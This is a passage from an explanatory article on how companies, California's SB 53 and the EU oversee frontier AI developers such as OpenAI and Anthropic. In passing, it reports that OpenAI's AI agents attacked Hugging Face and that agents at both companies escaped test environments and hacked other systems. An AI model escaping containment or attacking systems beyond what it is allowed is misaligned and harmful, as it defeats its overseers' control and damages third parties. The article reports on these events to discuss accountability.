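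NPR's account supports one part of Korbak's version. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so talking to evaluators was part of the job. But an authorised contact can still share something without permission. To judge whether Korbak broke a rule, an outsider would need to see the messages, the policy at the time and how OpenAI treated similar cases, none of which is public.

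The dismissals can affect later reviews whichever account is correct. Employees who saw a designated contact lose their job after dealing with METR may now share less, and reviewers can't easily measure what they withhold. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing the rules on what staff may tell assessors and by letting assessors receive confidential reports from anyone. Korbak concluded in November that Altman's pledge of employee-like access had been an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back.

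### What California's law adds

The arrangements described so far depend on companies' consent. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, removes some of that choice. It applies most fully to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

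Under the act, a company that breaks its own framework may be committing an offence, where before it risked embarrassment. It can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days. The company can redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but has to describe the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two.

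California has no routine right to inspect a company, and legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from an earlier draft of the act. The state can easily see whether a company has a framework, but to learn whether the company followed it, the state depends mainly on incident reports, the company's own risk summaries and whistleblowers. The act protects safety staff who report certain dangers or violations to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. Private evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so an employee who took the same concern to an embedded reviewer could have less protection.

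In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the act by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. Fortune reported that OpenAI disputed this, saying that the safeguards applied only if such a model could also act on its own over long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Even an inspector who established the model's capabilities could not settle what the ambiguous wording required. As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have announced any penalty under the act.

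### What the EU can check

The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their sale. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's August article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*.

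The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, and it can appoint independent experts to test the model. It can therefore check a company's claims against the model itself, which California's act does not provide for. Some of the expertise may come from METR, which already gives technical help to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. METR's experience inside companies could make the EU's checks better informed, but the same small group of specialists could end up advising the regulator and reviewing the companies.

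The Commission had not announced a fine under these powers by early December. It had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

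Those cases may depend on whether the law covers the activity. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act therefore doesn't cover the agents' escapes. OpenAI's terms leave a similar gap, since Transluce cannot publish results on models that exist only inside the company. California's law does cover internal use. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from that use, but the companies write those summaries themselves.
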